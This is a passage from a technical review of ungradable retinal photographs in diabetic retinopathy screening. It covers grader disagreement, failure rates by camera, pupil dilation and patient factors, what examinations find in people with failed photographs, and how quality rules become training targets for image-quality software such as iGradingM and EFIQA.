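The Kenyan figures show how much the third grader's role could matter. Among the photographs the third grader rejected, 96 had verdicts from both of the other graders, who both rejected 48, split on 18 and both accepted 30. Those 30 would have entered a dataset as gradable if the third grader had settled only the splits, but as ungradable if the third grader had had the final say on every photograph.

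Some studies exclude photographs on which their graders disagree, including *Deep Learning Fundus Image Analysis for Diabetic Retinopathy and Macular Edema Grading*, which also labelled gradability. That gives clean labels but removes the hard cases, so software tested on the remaining photographs can look much better than it is. Chan, Tang and colleagues cite a quality model that had an area under the curve of 100% on photographs that graders had labelled unanimously, meaning that it ranked every good photograph above every bad one. When disputed photographs were added, the score fell to about 55%, where 50% is guessing.

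Averaging graders' scores keeps more of the detail, but two photographs can have the same average when graders agree about one and are divided over the other. Gong and colleagues averaged the scores of six ophthalmologists, giving the three more experienced ones twice the weight of the others. The ophthalmologists discussed large differences and adjusted their scores before averaging, so the published spread probably understates how much they first disagreed.

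Developers can also keep every vote. *Data-Centric Label Smoothing for Explainable Glaucoma Screening from Eye Fundus Images* (2024) builds disagreement between graders into the training labels instead of using only the final verdict. Applied to quality, a photograph that two of three graders rejected could carry a label of 0.67, which marks it as doubtful. The developer still has to choose a cutoff for requesting a retake. The votes also do not show whether the graders disagreed about blur or framing, unless they recorded their reasons.

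### What a test of software can show

Disagreement between graders limits how well any software can appear to perform. If a quality check copied Danish controller A perfectly, its results would depend entirely on which labels were treated as correct. These figures, calculated from the table of 1,000 photographs, show how the results would differ.

| Label that counts as the truth | Sensitivity of the quality check | False rejection rate |
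|---|---:|---:|
| Controller B's verdict | 59% | 6% |
| Ungradable if either controller fails it | 71% | 0% |
| Ungradable only if both fail it | 100% | 6% |

The software is the same in all three rows and judges every photograph exactly as an experienced professional did. A published sensitivity of 59% could therefore come from a poor quality check, or from a good one scored against a different grader's judgments.

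Disagreement between graders does not explain every software failure. The analysis software in the Danish practices was supposed to flag poor photographs but flagged none, not even those that both controllers had rejected.

Software trained on one grader's labels learns that person's habits along with the rules. If the grader is lenient about dark edges, the software will be too. Nderitu and colleagues trained their software on one ophthalmologist's labels. At two of its three cutoffs, the software agreed with that ophthalmologist better than the other ophthalmologist did (kappa 0.69 against 0.59). Some of the advantage may come from copying that ophthalmologist's habits, which would not help with anyone else's patients.

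Comparisons between software and human graders can also favour the graders if they, unlike the software, helped to make the labels. De Vente and colleagues scored their graders against final labels made this way. When two graders agreed, their verdict became the label, so both were counted as correct. When they disagreed, the adjudicator had to side with one of them, because there were only two possible verdicts. Two graders who agree 89.2% of the time would therefore average 94.6% against the final label, even if many of their shared verdicts were wrong.

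A label that combines several graders' judgments can be more reliable than any one grader's, so disagreement between individuals does not limit how good software can become. If three graders are each right 85% of the time and make their mistakes independently, a majority vote is right about 94% of the time. Software trained on such votes could learn to be more consistent than the individual graders.

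*Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues, 2019) compared software with the graders in Thailand's national screening programme. Retina specialists reviewed a sample of the photographs on which the two disagreed about gradability for diabetic retinopathy. The specialists agreed with the software 70.9% of the time and with the programme's graders 29.0%. On gradability for macular oedema, which is swelling at the centre of the retina, they agreed with each about equally often.

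The specialists reviewed only a sample of the disputes, so the comparison cannot reveal mistakes that the software and the graders shared. The 94% calculation has a similar weakness, because graders' mistakes are not independent. Graders tend to struggle with the same borderline photographs, and those who learned from the same teacher may all be too strict or all too lenient. Adding more of them to the vote would not correct these shared mistakes.

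## Whose photographs fail, and what is found when those people are examined?

Ungradable photographs are most common among older people and people with cataract or small pupils. When clinicians examine people whose photographs are ungradable, they often find cataract, but sight-threatening retinopathy does not seem to be much more common than in people with gradable photographs. All of this evidence comes from photographs that staff took of patients.

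### Counting photographs, eyes and people

The same visits produce quite different failure rates depending on whether a programme counts photographs, eyes or people. *Diabetic retinopathy screenings in West Virginia* describes 2,756 people with diabetes whose primary care clinics photographed their retinas without eye drops. Retina specialists could grade at least one eye in 2,327 people and both eyes in 1,940.

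| What counts as a failure | Failures | Rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| A person with no gradable eye | 429 of 2,756 people | 15.6% |
| An ungradable eye | 1,245 of 5,512 eyes | 22.6% |
| A person with at least one ungradable eye | 816 of 2,756 people | 29.6% |

The 29.6% figure is the best estimate of how many people need another examination, because retinopathy can be worse in the eye that could not be assessed.

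Failure rates also depend on whom the researchers leave out. In the Liberian study, Sam and colleagues counted one photograph per eye, and graders rejected 846 of 3,164 (26.7%). Of 1,357 people, 159 (11.7%) had no gradable eye. The team had already excluded 232 other adults because optometrists could not get good enough photographs after repeated attempts. Of those adults, 203 had dense cataract, and most of the others had a pterygium, a growth of tissue from the white of the eye across the cornea.

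The published counts imply that those 232 people had 62 gradable photographs between them, so 170 to 201 of them had no gradable photograph of either eye. Adding them to the 159 people already counted as failures gives a failure rate of 21 to 23% among the 1,589 adults photographed, about twice the published rate.

A screening programme in the Bronx, New York City, shows the same problem. Dahlan, Suman and colleagues (2023), in *In a Large Healthcare System in the Bronx, Teleretinal Triaging*, report that only 1.4% of 4,497 photographs were completely ungradable and another 11.5% were partly ungradable. However, the study had excluded anyone whom technicians could not photograph, for example because of a cloudy lens.

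### Drops, cameras and operators

*Mydriasis in Diabetic Eye Screening* (Ghatge and Scanlon, 2026) reviews the evidence on whether programmes still need eye drops. *Population screening for diabetic retinopathy without mydriasis* (Hookway, Ayres and Richards, 2026) is a similar review for Public Health Wales, which is considering whether to stop giving drops to everyone. The table combines figures from both reviews with results from individual programmes and studies.

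| Setting and camera | Unit | Without drops | With drops |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| English study used to plan the national programme | People | 19.7% | 3.7% |
| Irish national programme, 2018–2022 | Appointments | – | 4.9% (drops for most people) |
| Six studies in the Welsh review | Varied | 13.8% (median) | – |
| American Indian and Alaska Native programme, flash camera | People | 18.8% | – |
| Same programme, ultrawide-field camera | People | 2.7% | – |
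| Three newer cameras, English studies | Photographs | 3.3–5.1% | 1.7–3.4% (drops only if needed) |
| Hand-held camera, Sri Lanka | Image sets | 24–30% | 5–7% |
| Hand-held camera, study of 2,793 people with diabetes | Eyes | – | 5.8% |
| Smartphone-based camera, Liberia | Photographs | 26.7% | – |

Results in the six studies in the Welsh review ranged from 9.4% to 50.3%, so the median is a poor prediction for any one clinic. England's standard is for fewer than 8% of photographs to be ungradable.

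Scotland gives pupil-dilating drops only when a photograph taken without them is inadequate, an approach called staged mydriasis. About 30% of people there need drops, according to Hookway and colleagues, but the share rises with age, from 8.9% at 35 to 44 to 62% at 85 and over.

The newer cameras in the table use confocal scanning or a similar method. A confocal camera lights one small part of the retina at a time and blocks most of the light scattered from other parts of the eye. These cameras can work through pupils of 2.5 to 3.0 mm. Ghatge and Scanlon describe tests of three of these cameras, two in a group of 1,497 people with diabetes and the third in a group of 1,050. Scanlon led those studies, and his department has received research grants from all three manufacturers. The cameras have been expensive, although cheaper models are appearing.

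In the American Indian and Alaska Native programme, the gap between 18.8% and 2.7% probably overstates the effect of the camera itself. Clinics did not assign patients to cameras at random. Staff using the flash camera also had to take five pairs of photographs of each eye, compared with one pair on the ultrawide-field camera, and readers could call a set ungradable if some photographs were missing. Each extra flash could also make the pupil narrow.

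The failure rate also depends on whether people or software judge the photographs. In a study reported in Review of Optometry's *Study Shows Potential of AI-Powered Diabetic Eye Screenings*, staff used a hand-held camera to photograph the eyes of 2,793 people with diabetes after they had drops. Human graders called 5.8% of the 5,585 eyes ungradable, while the software called 15.4% ungradable.

Operators can affect the quality of photographs as much as cameras do. The Hospitalist, a medical news publication, reports on a study in which 42.5% of photographs from primary care were ungradable, compared with 14.5% from specialist clinics. Every operator had received training, but some of the primary care photographs showed an eyelid or the curtains. In the American Indian and Alaska Native programme, 21.0% of people had ungradable photographs in the region east of the Mississippi, where clinics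 had joined more recently and staff were less experienced, compared with 13.0% in the Southwest. An Italian study in the Welsh review found fewer failures at clinics that screened more patients. A person using a camera at home for the first time would have less experience than any of these operators.

### Who is most likely to fail?

*Prevalence of diabetic retinopathy and diabetic macular edema* gives a detailed breakdown for the American Indian and Alaska Native programme, where 7,414 of 53,998 people had ungradable photographs.

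| Age | Ungradable | Years since diabetes diagnosis | Ungradable |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| Under 50 | 6.8% | Under 1 | 8.1% |
| 50–59 | 11.4% | 1–5 | 9.5% |
| 60–69 | 19.3% | 6–10 | 11.7% |
| 70 and over | 31.8% | Over 10 | 19.9% |

Recent blood glucose control made little difference. The rate stayed between 12.7% and 13.8% whether people's average glucose was near normal or very high.

A camera tested on young people can look better than it would in a screening programme, because age has a large effect on performance and many of the people screened are over 60. *The English National Screening Programme for diabetic retinopathy 2003–2016* dismisses small studies of young people for this reason.

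Much of the effect of age seems to come through the lens and the pupil. Brennan and colleagues analysed 366,528 Irish appointments and found that cataract multiplied the odds of failure by about 18. In a model that included cataract and other factors, each year of diabetes raised the odds by about 5%, but each year of age by only about 1%.

Photographs of people with poor eyesight or a strong glasses prescription also fail more often. A Spanish study in the Welsh review compared 211 ungradable photographs with 211 gradable ones from people of the same age and sex. The odds of failure were about 13 times as high for people with a very strong prescription, though the true figure could be anywhere from 3 to 67. The odds were about 5 times as high for people with corrected vision worse than 20/40, who must be closer than 20 feet to read what most people can read at 40.

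The UK Biobank, a large study of volunteers, shows whose photographs fail outside a diabetes clinic. *UK Biobank retinal imaging grading* (Warwick, Curran and colleagues, 2022) covers 68,504 people who were photographed without drops, once in each eye or in one eye only. For 4,137 of them (6.0%), no photograph could be graded. People with an ungradable image of at least one eye were older and more likely to be men, to live in deprived areas and to be from ethnic groups other than White. They were also more likely to have each of the illnesses that the team considered, and to take insulin or medicine for blood pressure or cholesterol.

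These comparisons do not allow for age. Older people have more illnesses and more cataracts, so illness itself may explain little of the link between illness and failed photographs. The rate is higher in men elsewhere too, including in the American Indian and Alaska Native programme, where 15.0% of men and 12.7% of women had ungradable photographs.

### Pupil, lens, pigment or camera?

Several of these causes often occur in the same eye. The clearest evidence on pupil size comes from photographing the same people before and after drops that widen the pupil. In Sri Lanka, the average pupil was 2.01 mm wide, but the hand-held camera needed 3.5 mm. Piyasena and colleagues report that 43.4% of people had at least one ungradable eye before drops and 12.8% after.

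The Sri Lankan figures also help to separate the effect of a small pupil from that of a cloudy lens. One of the two physicians rejected 412 image sets taken without drops, and in 285 of these the eye had a cloudy lens. After drops, the same physician rejected only 98 sets. Even if all 98 came from eyes with cloudy lenses, about two-thirds of the 285 must have become gradable, so in most cases the cloudy lens alone did not prevent a gradable photograph.

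Cataract accounts for more of the failures that remain after pupil-dilating drops. Brennan and colleagues cite an English study of 3,650 people photographed with drops, in which 57% of the ungradable photographs came from eyes with an obvious central cataract and 21% from eyes with early cataract.

UK Biobank also took an OCT scan of each eye with the same machine that took the photograph. OCT shows the retina in cross-section using near-infrared light, which does not make the pupil narrow and passes through a hazy lens more easily than visible light. Only 216 of 68,497 people, or 0.3%, had no gradable scan, so most of the people whose photographs failed had eyes that OCT could still image. The scans covered only the macula, so they could not replace the photographs.

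The team also found more missing or ungradable images of left eyes than of right eyes. If staff usually photographed the right eye first, the flash would have narrowed both pupils before they photographed the left.

The effect of pigment is harder to assess. An American study in the Welsh review found ungradable photographs in 13.3% of people from ethnic minorities and 5.5% of White people, although the minority participants were younger. Ghatge and Scanlon suggest that darker irises, and possibly darker retinas, need a brighter flash from a conventional camera, so the pupils take longer to recover before the second eye can be photographed. This is plausible but has not been properly tested. Hookway and colleagues point out that an Iranian study attributed a high failure rate to dark irises without recording anyone's eye colour. Ethnic groups may also differ in how often people have untreated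 cataract and in which clinics they use.

The English tests of newer cameras have not yet shown whether the cameras work equally well for everyone. In January 2026, Ghatge and Scanlon were still waiting for results from a study comparing people of Asian and Afro-Caribbean background with White people. If pigment causes some failures, a quality check developed mainly on photographs of White people could require more retakes from other people.

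### What did examinations find?

Three sources report how many people with ungradable photographs had retinopathy.

| Group with ungradable photographs | Any retinopathy found | Comparison | Retina still not assessed |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| Scotland, 3,567 people at their next screening | 10.0% | 19.3% of people graded at first screening | 28.4% |
| American Indian and Alaska Native programme, 799 people examined within a year | 33.6% | 20.0% of people with gradable photographs | – |
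| Sri Lanka, 412 image sets taken without drops | 23.8% | 21.7% of all participants | About 10% |

*Diabetic retinopathy at diagnosis of type 2 diabetes in Scotland* reports the next screening results of 3,567 people whose photographs had been ungradable. Of these, 2,198 (61.6%) had no retinopathy, 356 had some, and 1,013 had ungradable photographs again. The paper does not explain why more than 70% had a usable result the next time. Some may have had cataract surgery in between, and others may have had a better photographer.

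The 10.0% is a minimum, because nobody knows how many of the 1,013 had retinopathy. If about a third of them did, the rate for the whole group would match the 19.3% found in people with gradable photographs. If all of them did, it would be 38.4%. Some of the 356 may also have developed retinopathy after the first visit. The study therefore cannot show whether retinopathy was more or less common among people with ungradable photographs.

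In the American Indian and Alaska Native programme, retinopathy looked more common among people with ungradable photographs (33.6%) than among those with gradable ones (20.0%). But the people with ungradable photographs had generally had diabetes for longer, which itself raises the risk of retinopathy. Among people with gradable photographs, 5.5% of those in their first year of diabetes had retinopathy, compared with 40.2% of those who had had diabetes for more than 10 years. Applying the programme's rates for each duration of diabetes to the people with ungradable photographs gives an expected prevalence of about 26%, so duration could explain nearly half of the gap.

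The gap was smaller for sight-threatening disease. Of the 799 people, 0.6% had severe retinopathy without new vessels, 2.6% had new vessels or related bleeding, and 2.9% had macular oedema. Macular oedema can occur alongside either of the other two, so between 3.2% and 6.1% had sight-threatening disease. The rate among people with gradable photographs was 4.2%, and the same adjustment for duration raises the expected figure to 5.7%.

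This comparison has weaknesses. The findings for the 799 came from diagnosis codes in medical records, while the comparison figures came from trained readers. The codes for 24.0% of the 799 recorded only "background" retinopathy with no severity, so some of these cases could have been severe. The 799 had also all attended an eye examination within a year, and people with symptoms may have been more likely to go.

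A study in Sri Lanka was a fairer test because the team sent every participant to a retina specialist, whether or not their photographs were good. Moderate or worse retinopathy affected 3.9% of the eyes whose photographs failed when taken without drops, compared with 5.0% of participants overall. The study excluded people who had already had eye screening or treatment, so it included few with advanced disease, and a modest difference remains possible. About a tenth of the failed image sets have no retinopathy grade. The specialist could not see into some eyes, nearly all of which had advanced cataract.

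### Is an ungradable photograph a warning sign?

There are good reasons to suspect that ungradable photographs can be a sign of retinopathy. Abnormal new vessels can bleed into the gel that fills the eye, and the blood can hide the retina from the camera. Long-standing diabetes damages the retina, and it also stiffens the pupil and makes cataract more likely, so the people with the most retinopathy might well have the worst photographs.

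However, bleeding from new vessels does not seem to explain many failures. In a study in the Welsh review, researchers identified the cause of some of the ungradable photographs taken at clinics in the United States. Of the photographs with an identified cause, 53% were ungradable because of cataract and 6% because of the most advanced stage of retinopathy.

In the Spanish comparison of matched patients, moderate retinopathy roughly tripled the odds of an ungradable photograph, but mild, severe and proliferative disease showed no clear association. If retinopathy itself were causing many of the failures, the most advanced stage should show the strongest link. The result for moderate disease may be partly chance, although the study may also have included too few people with advanced disease to detect a link.

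An ungradable photograph is therefore weak evidence of retinopathy, but the person still needs an examination. Among the Liberian patients, the eye clinic found referable retinopathy in 10 people. One of them had an ungradable photograph, and the graders had not detected the disease.

The evidence on cataract is much stronger. In Sri Lanka, 285 eyes had cloudy lenses and ungradable photographs, and 85 of them were cloudy enough to need a cataract assessment. After the full examination, the specialist judged that 37 eyes needed urgent surgery, equal to about 9% of the image sets that failed without drops. These patients would benefit from a referral even if they had no retinopathy.

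The eye clinic in Liberia examined 218 people and found cataract in 88, pterygium in 39 and glaucoma in 35. These figures do not measure how often an ungradable photograph leads to one of these diagnoses, because the team had also referred people for other eye problems.

A failed photograph is probably stronger evidence of cataract if the failure persists after dilating drops and several attempts by a skilled photographer. Software that suggested cataract after a single failed self-taken photograph would alarm many people with clear lenses, so its advice should depend on the number of failed attempts.

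### What happens when researchers leave the failures out?

Many studies calculate their main results only from people with gradable photographs. If those people are healthier or easier to assess than the rest, the results don't represent everyone who came for screening.

In the Liberian study, 28 of the 80 people who already knew they had diabetes (35%) had no gradable photograph of either eye, compared with 131 of the other 1,277 (about 10%). Excluding people without gradable photographs removed more than a third of those who knew they had diabetes, the group that diabetic eye screening is for. The people excluded were also older, with an average age of 51 compared with 43, and twice as likely to have high blood pressure.

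Cataract was about as common among the 159 people with no gradable eye (5.7%) as among the rest (5.9%). The team had excluded people with dense cataract at the start, so the comparison does not show that cataract has no effect on the photographs.

Leaving out people whose photographs fail can also distort estimates of how common retinopathy is. In the American Indian and Alaska Native programme, 20.0% of people with gradable photographs had retinopathy. If the 33.6% found among the 799 re-examined people applied to everyone with ungradable photographs, the overall figure would be 21.9%. The difference is small because only 14% of people had ungradable photographs. The difference could be larger for people aged 70 and over, since almost a third of them are missing from the main results.

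Accuracy figures can depend heavily on how ungradable images are counted. When Piyasena and colleagues left out ungradable image sets taken without drops, one physician correctly cleared 99.7% of eyes without referable retinopathy. The figure fell to 71.7% when they counted those sets as referrals, as a clinic would have to.

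## How can clinical rules be turned into training targets?

A developer trains a quality check by giving the software thousands of photographs, each paired with the answer it should produce, called the training target. The target might be one word, such as "ungradable", a score, or a map of the parts of the retina that are visible. A formula called a loss function measures how far the software's answer is from the target, and training adjusts the software to reduce this loss.

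Some clinical rules are much easier to turn into training targets than others. Field definition can be measured, but clarity depends on whether a grader would see disease if it were there, which nobody can observe in a healthy eye. Applying the rules on visible disease and on judging all the photographs of an eye together requires information that a verdict on one photograph leaves out. In all the work described here, staff took the photographs, not patients.

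### Field definition is geometry

Software that tests field definition has to find the optic disc, the fovea and the edge of the picture. It can then check the distances between them, measured in disc diameters (DD). To train the software, annotators can mark the fovea and trace the disc on sample photographs, and the loss can be the distance between the marked and predicted positions. Annotators don't have to decide whether a photograph is gradable, so this target avoids much of the disagreement between graders.

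The geometry of the photograph limits how much aiming error the Scottish rule allows. The rule requires the whole disc to be visible with a rim of retina around it, and the fovea to be at least 2 disc diameters from the edge. This example assumes that the photograph is a full circle 45 degrees across and that the disc is 5.5 degrees wide, with its centre 15.5 degrees from the fovea and level with it. In a perfectly aimed photograph, the fovea is at the centre, 22.5 degrees from the edge.

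Two disc diameters (DD) is 11 degrees, so the picture can shift by 22.5 − 11 = 11.5 degrees in any direction before the fovea is too close to the edge. The far side of the disc is 15.5 + 2.75 = 18.25 degrees from the centre, so a shift of more than 22.5 − 18.25 = 4.25 degrees directly away from the disc cuts part of it off.

| Direction in which the picture shifts | Largest shift allowed | What goes wrong beyond that |
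|---|---:|---|
| Towards the disc | 11.5° | Fovea too close to the edge |
| Straight up or down | 11.5° | Fovea too close to the edge |
| Diagonally away from the disc | 5.5° | Disc cut off |
| Directly away from the disc | 4.25° | Disc cut off |

The last two figures are slightly smaller because the rim must be visible. If the person looks too far towards the temple, the picture shifts away from the disc, and 4 degrees is only about two thumb widths at arm's length.

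A camera designer could even out these allowances without changing the rule. Moving the target about 3.6 degrees towards the nose would centre the picture between the two limits, so it could shift by about 7.9 degrees in any direction.

The English rules allow larger shifts because only one landmark has to be correctly placed in each photograph. On the same assumptions, the photograph centred on the macula can shift by up to 11.5 degrees and the one centred on the disc by up to 8.75 degrees. However, each eye needs an extra flash.

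The disc is an imperfect unit of measurement because its size varies between people. If a person's disc were 6.5 degrees wide, the two Scottish limits would fall from 11.5 and 4.25 degrees to 9.5 and 3.75, even though the camera captured the same amount of retina. Software that overestimates the disc's width also makes the rule stricter.

Missing landmarks are a more serious problem. If the software cannot find the disc, the person may have looked the wrong way or haze may be hiding it. The software must use its clarity result to tell these cases apart, because the person needs to change their gaze only if they looked the wrong way.

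### Clarity needs a stand-in

Scotland's definition depends on whether a grader would have seen referable disease if it were present. Most eyes have none, so their photographs cannot show this directly. Programmes instead check whether small blood vessels are visible, because every eye has them. *TREND database*, which describes photographs of healthy young people, explains that the small vessels near the macula are similar in colour and size to microaneurysms. If a grader can see those vessels, a microaneurysm beside them would probably be visible too.

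This also gives graders something to rank. *Telemedicine screening of retinal diseases with a handheld portable non-mydriatic fundus camera* describes a four-level scale based on the vessels around the macula:

- **Excellent:** small vessels are clearly visible and sharp.
- **Good:** small vessels are clearly visible but not sharp.
- **Fair:** vessels are not clearly visible, but third-generation branches can still be made out.
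- **Inadequate:** third-generation branches cannot be made out.

The visibility of vessels near the macula is an imperfect measure of image quality. The fovea has no vessels, so this measure can miss a small smudge there. It also does not detect an eyelid that covers the lower part of the picture. Diabetes can block small vessels, so a sharp photograph of a damaged retina may resemble a blurred photograph of a healthy one.

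### From the 2006 methods to iGradingM

Two methods published in 2006 automated these judgements in different ways. *EFIQA* (Wang, Morano and colleagues, 2026) credits Alan Fleming's group at the University of Aberdeen with an early demonstration that visible vessels, especially near the macula, indicate the quality of a photograph. Fleming's group measured anatomy directly and tested clarity and field definition separately.

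Meindert Niemeijer's group judged photographs without locating the vessels. Their software passed each photograph through a set of filters, grouped the responses into clusters and learned the mixture of clusters and colours that distinguishes normal photographs from poor ones. This avoided errors from badly traced vessels, but the result was harder to explain to a camera operator than a vessel measurement, which can at least show that the detail near the fovea is missing.

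The Aberdeen approach became part of iGradingM, the software that Scotland uses to sort screening photographs. Philip, Fleming and colleagues (2007), in *The efficacy of automated "disease/no disease" grading for diabetic retinopathy*, describe how the early version worked:

1. The software fits part of an ellipse to the large vessels that arch around the macula, and finds the disc as a circular shape at the end of the ellipse.
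2. It searches for the fovea as a dark area at a set distance from the disc, along the ellipse's centreline.
3. It checks the positions of both landmarks and whether both vessel arches are in the picture.
4. It measures the length of the small vessels visible within 1.75 DD of the fovea.

To be adequate, a photograph has to pass the tests of both field definition and clarity. If each eye has at least one adequate photograph, the software searches the adequate photographs for microaneurysms and small haemorrhages. Otherwise, it sends the patient's photographs to a human grader.

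Philip and colleagues tested the system on 6,722 patients in north-east Scotland, and it flagged 552 of the 553 whose photographs were ungradable. Fleming, Goatman and colleagues (*Automated grading for diabetic retinopathy*, 2010) then audited it on 33,535 patients from Glasgow and Fife before national use. It flagged 1,824 of the 1,827 patients with ungradable photographs (99.8%).

That figure is the sensitivity of the software's single combined result, not of the quality check alone. The result is positive if the photographs are poor or if the software detects a possible microaneurysm. Some ungradable photographs may have passed the quality check and been flagged only because a speck of dirt looked like a microaneurysm. The combined result was also positive for 49.6% of patients with no visible retinopathy.

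This many false alarms are tolerable in Scotland because each one takes only some of a grader's time, and the software still cleared 36.3% of patients without human grading. At home, a false alarm about quality would mean retaking the photograph with another flash, so a check for patients can't use iGradingM's cutoff unchanged.

Scotland has used the iGradingM software for the first stage of grading in diabetic eye screening since 2011, according to the UK National Screening Committee (2021). The rest of the United Kingdom still relied on human graders, The Ophthalmologist's *Keeping an eye on diabetes* reported in April 2026. In *Assessment of Automated Disease Detection in Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Using Two-Field Photography*, Goatman, Charnley and colleagues (2011) tested the software on 8,271 screening visits in South London, first using both standard photographs of each eye and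 then the macular photograph alone. A more recent deep-learning system, trained on photographs from the Scottish programme, gave fewer false alarms than iGradingM at the same sensitivity.

Methods based on measured features have continued alongside deep learning, in which a network learns which features matter. In *Explainable Fundus Image Curation and Lesion Detection in Diabetic Retinopathy*, Mihai and Groza (2025) sort photographs into good and bad using six measured features, including brightness, sharpness and a measure of vessel-like shapes. They chose this approach partly because the decisions of deep networks are hard to explain.

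### Labels and their losses

The simplest target for a deep network is a yes-or-no label, which Nderitu and colleagues used for their photographs from India. The usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct answer. For an ungradable photograph, the loss is about 0.11 if the network gives "ungradable" a probability of 0.9 and about 2.30 if it gives a probability of 0.1, so training strongly discourages confident mistakes.

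A yes-or-no label does not distinguish between a blink, a cataract and a wrong gaze, and it hides differences in how quality is defined. For example, Mihai and Groza obtained 806 good and 441 bad photographs by combining several public collections that defined quality differently.

A single programme's archive can have the same problem. Philip and colleagues quote Scotland's 2004 definition, under which a photograph failed if the major vessels were significantly blurred over more than a third of it and there was no referable disease. The current rule requires much finer vessels around the fovea to be visible. A photograph with clear major vessels and blurred small ones could have passed in 2004 but would fail now, and a network trained on labels from both periods would learn a mixture of the two rules.

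Ordered levels keep more information than a pass/fail label. *Evaluation of Retinal Image Quality Assessment Networks in Different Color-spaces* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) introduced EyeQ, a widely used collection of 28,792 photographs from EyePACS, an American screening archive. Two experts sorted the photographs into "Good", "Usable" and "Reject", and the team discarded those with ambiguous labels. "Usable" photographs have faults that might mislead software, but an ophthalmologist can still identify the main structures and lesions. A developer could therefore accept "Usable" photographs if people will grade them and reject them if software will.

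Fu and colleagues trained their network with ordinary cross-entropy, which ignores the order of the levels. Suppose a photograph is "Good" and two networks each give that label a probability of 0.2. One gives the remaining 0.8 to "Usable" and the other gives it to "Reject". Both have a loss of 1.61, although the second mistake is worse.

A developer can make the loss reflect the order of the grades by training the network to predict separately whether the photograph is worse than "Good" and whether it is worse than "Usable". The two losses add up to 1.61 for the first network and 3.22 for the second.

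The extra step may matter little when the levels look clearly different. Chan and colleagues used ordinary cross-entropy for their three-level check of optic disc photographs. Their network misclassified 76 of 807 photographs from outside hospitals, but every mistake was by one level.

Fu and colleagues also shrank each photograph to 224 by 224 pixels before the network judged it. *A Deep Retinal Image Quality Assessment Network with Salient Structure Priors* (2020) describes a network that uses the same size and adds masks of large and tiny retinal structures. At that size the optic disc is about 27 pixels wide. A microaneurysm is usually less than a twelfth as wide as the disc, so it is at most about two pixels wide. The network therefore has to judge clarity mainly from coarser signs, such as overall haze.

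**Separate scores** show what is wrong with a photograph. *A deep learning system for detecting diabetic retinopathy across the disease spectrum* (Dai, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes DeepDR, which was developed on 666,383 photographs from a diabetes programme in Shanghai. Its scoring scheme gives 1 to 10 points for clarity, 1 to 10 for field definition and 0 to 10 for artefacts, such as a reflection or an eyelash. The total is clarity plus field definition minus artefacts, and a photograph that totals less than 12 is ungradable. DeepDRiD, a smaller public collection, also has separate labels for these three features.

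Adding the scores allows a strength in one area to make up for a failure in another, as two invented photographs show.

| Photograph | Clarity | Field | Artefacts | Total | Shanghai | Scotland |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|---|
| Perfectly sharp, but the disc is missing | 10 | 4 | 0 | 14 | Gradable | Inadequate |
| Perfectly framed, but third-generation vessels are not visible | 4 | 10 | 0 | 14 | Gradable | Inadequate |

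A developer can avoid this by keeping the scores separate and setting a minimum for each. Dai and colleagues also trained their network to give a separate yes-or-no result for each fault. The natural loss for this is the sum of one cross-entropy term per fault. The area under the curve was 0.968 for field definition, 0.938 for artefacts and 0.920 for clarity, which fits the idea that field definition is the easiest of the three to learn.

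The cause of a fault can matter more than its severity in deciding whether to retake a photograph. *Assessment of image quality on color fundus retinal images* describes a collection in which ophthalmologists divided poor photographs by whether an abnormality of the eye or an artefact had spoiled them. But the cause is not always visible in the photograph, as reviewers in the Irish audit found with cataract, so some labels of this kind would be guesses.

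A checklist can be turned into a continuous score. *FundaQ-8* (Lee, Asnir and colleagues, 2025) gives each photograph 0, 1 or 2 points for each of eight items: sharpness, coverage, colour, artefacts, vessels, macula, optic disc and optic cup. Dividing the total by 16 gives a score between 0 and 1. The cup is a hollow in the disc that matters for glaucoma, so a diabetic screening programme might leave that item out.

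The team scored 1,800 photographs this way and trained a network to predict the score. The loss was the squared difference between the predicted and actual scores, so predicting 0.8 for a photograph that scored 0.6 gives a loss of 0.04. On 270 test photographs the average error was 0.099, or about 1.6 of the 16 points. An error of that size could change whether a photograph passes if its score is near the cutoff, but not if its score is 1.0.

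The checklist has the same weakness as the Shanghai total. A photograph with full marks for everything except an invisible macula scores 14 out of 16, or 0.875. Lee and colleagues call scores in this range "good", but a diabetic screening programme could not use the photograph to rule out disease in the macula.

### Learning what should be visible

All of these targets reproduce a person's judgment of image quality. EFIQA, developed by Wang and colleagues, instead learns where vessels should be and treats their absence as a sign of poor quality. Training has two stages.

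In the first stage, existing software traces the vessels in good photographs. Wang and colleagues blank out blocks of each tracing and train a network to fill in the missing vessels. The loss is the squared difference between the completed tracing and the original. At the start of training, they hide at least 80% of each tracing, because a network that is given most of the vessels tends to copy them without learning how vessels are usually arranged. When the trained network processes the tracing of a blurred photograph, it adds vessels where they would usually be, and those additions mark the blurred areas.

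In the second stage, Wang and colleagues apply this to 4,064 photographs of mixed quality to produce a rough map of the poor areas in each. A small add-on to a general-purpose image network then learns to predict these maps from the photographs, so the finished system doesn't need the vessel tracings. The loss is cross-entropy for each small patch of the photograph. They give poor patches 20 times the weight of good ones so that the network cannot do well by calling almost everything good.

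The software can turn the finished map into a yes-or-no verdict by multiplying each patch's score by a weight, adding up the results and comparing the total with a cutoff. A diabetic screening programme could give more weight to the macula, and a glaucoma programme to the disc, without retraining the part that scores visibility.

In tests on three outside collections, EFIQA averaged 90.8% balanced accuracy, compared with 88.8% for the best network trained on quality labels. Balanced accuracy is the average of the shares of good and bad photographs that a method classifies correctly. The comparison slightly favours EFIQA because Wang and colleagues used labelled photographs from each collection to set its weights and cutoff, while two of the rival networks kept their original settings.

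On one of the collections, a much simpler method that measured only how much of the picture the traced vessels filled had a balanced accuracy of 86.3%, compared with 90.2% for EFIQA. This supports using vessels as a stand-in for clarity, at least where most bad photographs are obviously bad.

EFIQA also has the weaknesses of judging image quality by visible vessels. It sometimes marks the fovea as poor because it has few or no vessels, and it can do the same to areas where disease has cut off the blood supply. It does not check field definition or identify the type of fault. Wang and colleagues suggest adding the positions of the disc and macula, which would restore the measurements Fleming's group made in 2006.

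A model that maps visible retina, like the Verily camera's, can also be trained on many photographs in which people have outlined the clear areas, using a cross-entropy loss for each pixel. Outlining is slower than choosing one word per photograph, and EFIQA's main practical advantage is that nobody has to do it.

### Using later mistakes as the target

A quality check is meant to prevent grading mistakes, so a developer could train it to predict them. The target would be whether a grader or disease-detection software reaches the wrong answer from a given photograph. The loss could again be cross-entropy.

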